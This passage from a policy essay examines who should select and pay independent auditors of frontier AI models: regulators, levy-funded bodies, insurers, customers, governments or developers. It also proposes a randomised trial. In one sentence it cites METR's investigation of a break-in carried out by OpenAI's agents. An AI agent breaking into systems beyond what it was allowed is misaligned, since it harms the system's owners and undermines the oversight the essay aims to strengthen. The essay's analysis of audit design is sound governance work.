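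Re-testing would be harder for AI because assessors often have to decide what to measure, whereas two laboratories measuring the particles from one chimney can expect similar results. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" the job includes helping the client define what good performance is. If a second tester gets a different result, the first may have been lenient or may have measured something different. Paying auditors for accuracy would reward them for agreeing with the second tester, even when both were wrong.

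Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with between 34 and 42 private firms taking part each year. The colleges that checked their work could never compete with them for these plants. Frontier AI has a handful of specialist evaluators with different skills, so a simple lottery might assign an expert on AI deception to judge the risk of biological weapons. The people best qualified to re-test the work would often be competitors or former colleagues of the first team. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, and this would suit audits of frontier developers.

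Enforcement may matter as much as either of these differences. The dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest report, whereas a developer that faces no penalty for a bad result would have less reason to fix the problem, even if the assessor reported it truthfully.

### Assignment by a regulator or an industry body

A regulator could assign the assessor and still have the developer pay. The assessor could then write a harsh report without losing its next contract. The developer could still press the regulator to drop a strict assessor from the approved list, perhaps by questioning its technical competence. Assessors would also want to please whoever makes the assignments, and a regulator that has just declared an industry safe may not welcome evidence that it was wrong. If an industry body made the assignments, the conflict would be more obvious, because its members are the companies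 under assessment. Drawing assessors at random from a published list of specialists in each subject would limit both problems.

Most American proposals would have the government license "independent verification organisations" and let developers choose among them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain such organisations. A pilot in Connecticut lets the state approve up to five of them, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developer would typically still select and pay its certifier under such schemes. Licensing keeps out the least competent assessors, but developers can still look for the most lenient licensed one.

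OpenAI and Anthropic differ on who should choose and pay the assessor. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines provision by provision, would let each developer hire its own auditor. Anthropic's framework, also from June, calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. In September, OpenAI also endorsed the idea of compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

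Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the two and judges that OpenAI's version separates the builder from the tester less well. Fathom, a non-profit that helped develop the licensing model, wants verification to be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, but concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary checks more naturally than compulsory ones. This matters because competition for clients gives assessors a financial reason to be lenient.

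The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors, with public grants and competitions to ensure there are enough of them. Grants would help ease the shortage of experts, which assigning assessors would not do by itself.

### A levy on developers

Under a levy, developers pay into a common fund, and the fund's operator chooses and pays the assessors. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed this in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors after they had worked with one company for a set period.

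Suppose six frontier developers have combined AI revenue of $120 billion a year, and each needs one $10 million audit a year. The fund would spend $60 million on audits, $12 million on repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, and $12 million on administration. The total of $84 million would be 0.07% of the developers' revenue.

| Developer's yearly AI revenue | Number of developers | Each pays under a 0.07% levy | Each pays under an equal split |
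|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 2 | $28 million | $14 million |
| $15 billion | 2 | $10.5 million | $14 million |
| $5 billion | 2 | $3.5 million | $14 million |

An equal split would cost the smallest developers 0.28% of revenue and the largest 0.035%. Desai warned that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, which is a good argument for charging in proportion to revenue.

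The $10 million is a guess, since there is no standard audit of a frontier developer to base it on. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents used $400,000 of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. That figure excludes salaries. But even if every cost in the example were five times as high, the levy would be only 0.35% of revenue. Developers can afford this, though they may pass some of the cost on to customers.

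The fund's independence is a harder problem than its cost. In the example, each of the two largest developers supplies a third of the money. If contributions were voluntary, either could threaten to stop contributing after a harsh report. Dividing the bill differently would not solve this with only six payers. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed in law for several years would remove most of that leverage.

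A fund would also make assessors dependent on its managers. An assessor that annoyed them could lose nearly all its work, rather than the one client it risks losing today by annoying a developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recruit the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but the Forum should then have no say in which assessors the fund hires. A levy also wouldn't give assessors a right of access, so a developer could pay its full share and still withhold important records.

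### Payment by insurers

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for the harm a model causes has its own money at stake when it judges the risk. The Institute for Law and AI explains that this can make insurers act like private regulators, because safer customers make fewer claims and lower risk lets an insurer cut premiums and win business from rivals. Brundage and colleagues also think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more reason than the developer to want an accurate assessment.

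The developer still bears the cost through its premiums, and it can still shop around, so an insurer that accepts a questionnaire may win business from one that demands a month of testing. The insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit. With $2 billion of cover, it loses the same amount whether an accident causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that would distinguish a bad accident from a catastrophe, which is the difference that matters most with frontier models.

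A company that sells both insurance and certification, as AIUC does, may certify a doubtful product to sell a policy. Any resulting claims would hurt the company, but the salesperson may have collected the commission years earlier.

Insurers may not want to choose and pay assessors yet. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without checking customers' security well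 enough to reduce it.

Google has arranged AI insurance for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such deals as exceptions. The article also presents compulsory audits as a way to give insurers the information they need to write clearer policies. Relying on insurers to create the audit market is therefore hard, because they may need reliable audits before they will offer the insurance. A law could require audits and insurance together, starting with modest cover.

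### Payment by business customers

Banks and hospitals that buy AI have an interest in knowing whether it works. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to adoption, and that procurement and due diligence can reward safer products. Factory auditing provides some support for this, as auditors reported more violations when the brand paid than when the factory did.

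But customers have trouble sharing the bill. Suppose a thorough test of a diagnostic model costs $2 million and 200 hospitals want the result. Each could pay $10,000, but each would rather read the published report after the other 199 have paid for it. Showing the report only to hospitals that pay would give them a reason to contribute, but patients and regulators wouldn't see it.

An assessor hired by customers also has no contract with the developer, so the developer can refuse to show it anything confidential. Bonsall's results suggest that rating agencies paid by investors may have had the same disadvantage.

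Customers can pressure an assessor too. A bank that has spent two years building its systems around one model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe, especially if its own regulator will read the report. Customers are also more likely to pay for tests of accuracy and reliability than for tests of whether a stranger could use the model to make a weapon.

Brundage and colleagues list, as one possibility, having business users in high-stakes or regulated sectors pay the assessor. They also recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement. A government that buys a lot of AI could insist on choosing the assessor and seeing the full report, which a single hospital usually can't.

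### Direct government testing

When a government tests models itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, taxpayers pay for the work and the testers need no sales staff. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads similar evaluations. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the center early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

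Developers can still influence such testing through politics. President Trump signed an order on pre-release reviews in June 2026. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of early access was about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The accounting firm EY told its clients that the administration had shelved a previous draft after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. There may have been good reasons for a shorter review, since a 90-day wait is expensive in a fast-moving market, but the change cut the testers' time by about two-thirds before they had examined any models under the order.

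Secrecy makes this kind of pressure harder to notice. Officials finished a framework for the reviews by 1 August, as the order required. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it and objected to a confidential process.

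A government also has its own interests. It may promote its country's AI industry and buy models for its armed forces while judging whether those same models are safe. A testing agency would be better protected with a budget fixed for several years, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a duty to publish its results. It would also need a legal right of access, because a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

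### Keeping client payment and raising liability

Letting developers choose and pay their assessors has advantages. Developers can hire the specialists their systems need, they may share more with an assessor they have chosen, and nobody has to set up a fund or an agency. Under a bill in the New York State Legislature, large frontier developers would still hire their own verifier, but they could not make any payment depend on the result and would have to hand over unredacted versions of the documents they publish.

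Supporters of client payment can also argue that the threat of lawsuits would keep assessors honest. In the earlier example, with a penalty of $1.5 million, leniency was profitable when the chance of detection was below 10%. If a court could award $15 million, that threshold would fall to 1%. But the certifier earns only $2 million a year and would go bankrupt long before it paid $15 million, so most of the extra penalty would not deter it unless it had to carry insurance. Its insurer would then have a reason to check its work, but the insurance would also reduce the certifier's losses from a careless audit.

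Fathom found that nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. It warned that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators. This risk is serious in frontier AI, where a single lawsuit could close one of the few competent non-profits. A law could reduce the risk by making assessors liable only for negligence, capping their liability at a multiple of their fee, and leaving the developer responsible for the rest.

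Another approach is to put more liability on developers and let them organise the checking. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each developer bear part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophic failures. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another, and might set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. The mutual could hire the assessors. But its members might also want to learn their rivals' secrets, or agree to be lenient with one another. The assessors would therefore have to keep technical details from the members, and someone outside the industry would have to read the assessors' full reports.

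### Testing the options

Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model and call for research, saying that evidence on the alternatives is limited and that the best model for frontier AI remains unclear. That caution is reasonable, because the Gujarat experiment covered only one market, for pollution audits, and the money came from the study rather than from a levy. The experiment also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues point out that the people who re-test might eventually collude with the auditors.

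Changing who pays the assessor does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Assessors hired by a fund could be completely independent and still honestly report a meaningless score.

But uncertainty about the best model is also a reason to start trials, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification is the easiest place to hold one because it has a published standard, many clients and competing certifiers. An accreditation body could recruit 400 companies that were due for an audit and draw lots to decide which 200 would get an assigned certifier. It could then draw separately from the same 400 to decide which 200 would have part of the audit repeated by another team. About 100 companies would get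 both changes and about 100 neither. Researchers could then estimate the effects of assignment and re-testing separately, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. They would need a larger trial to measure precisely how much the effect of each change depends on the other.
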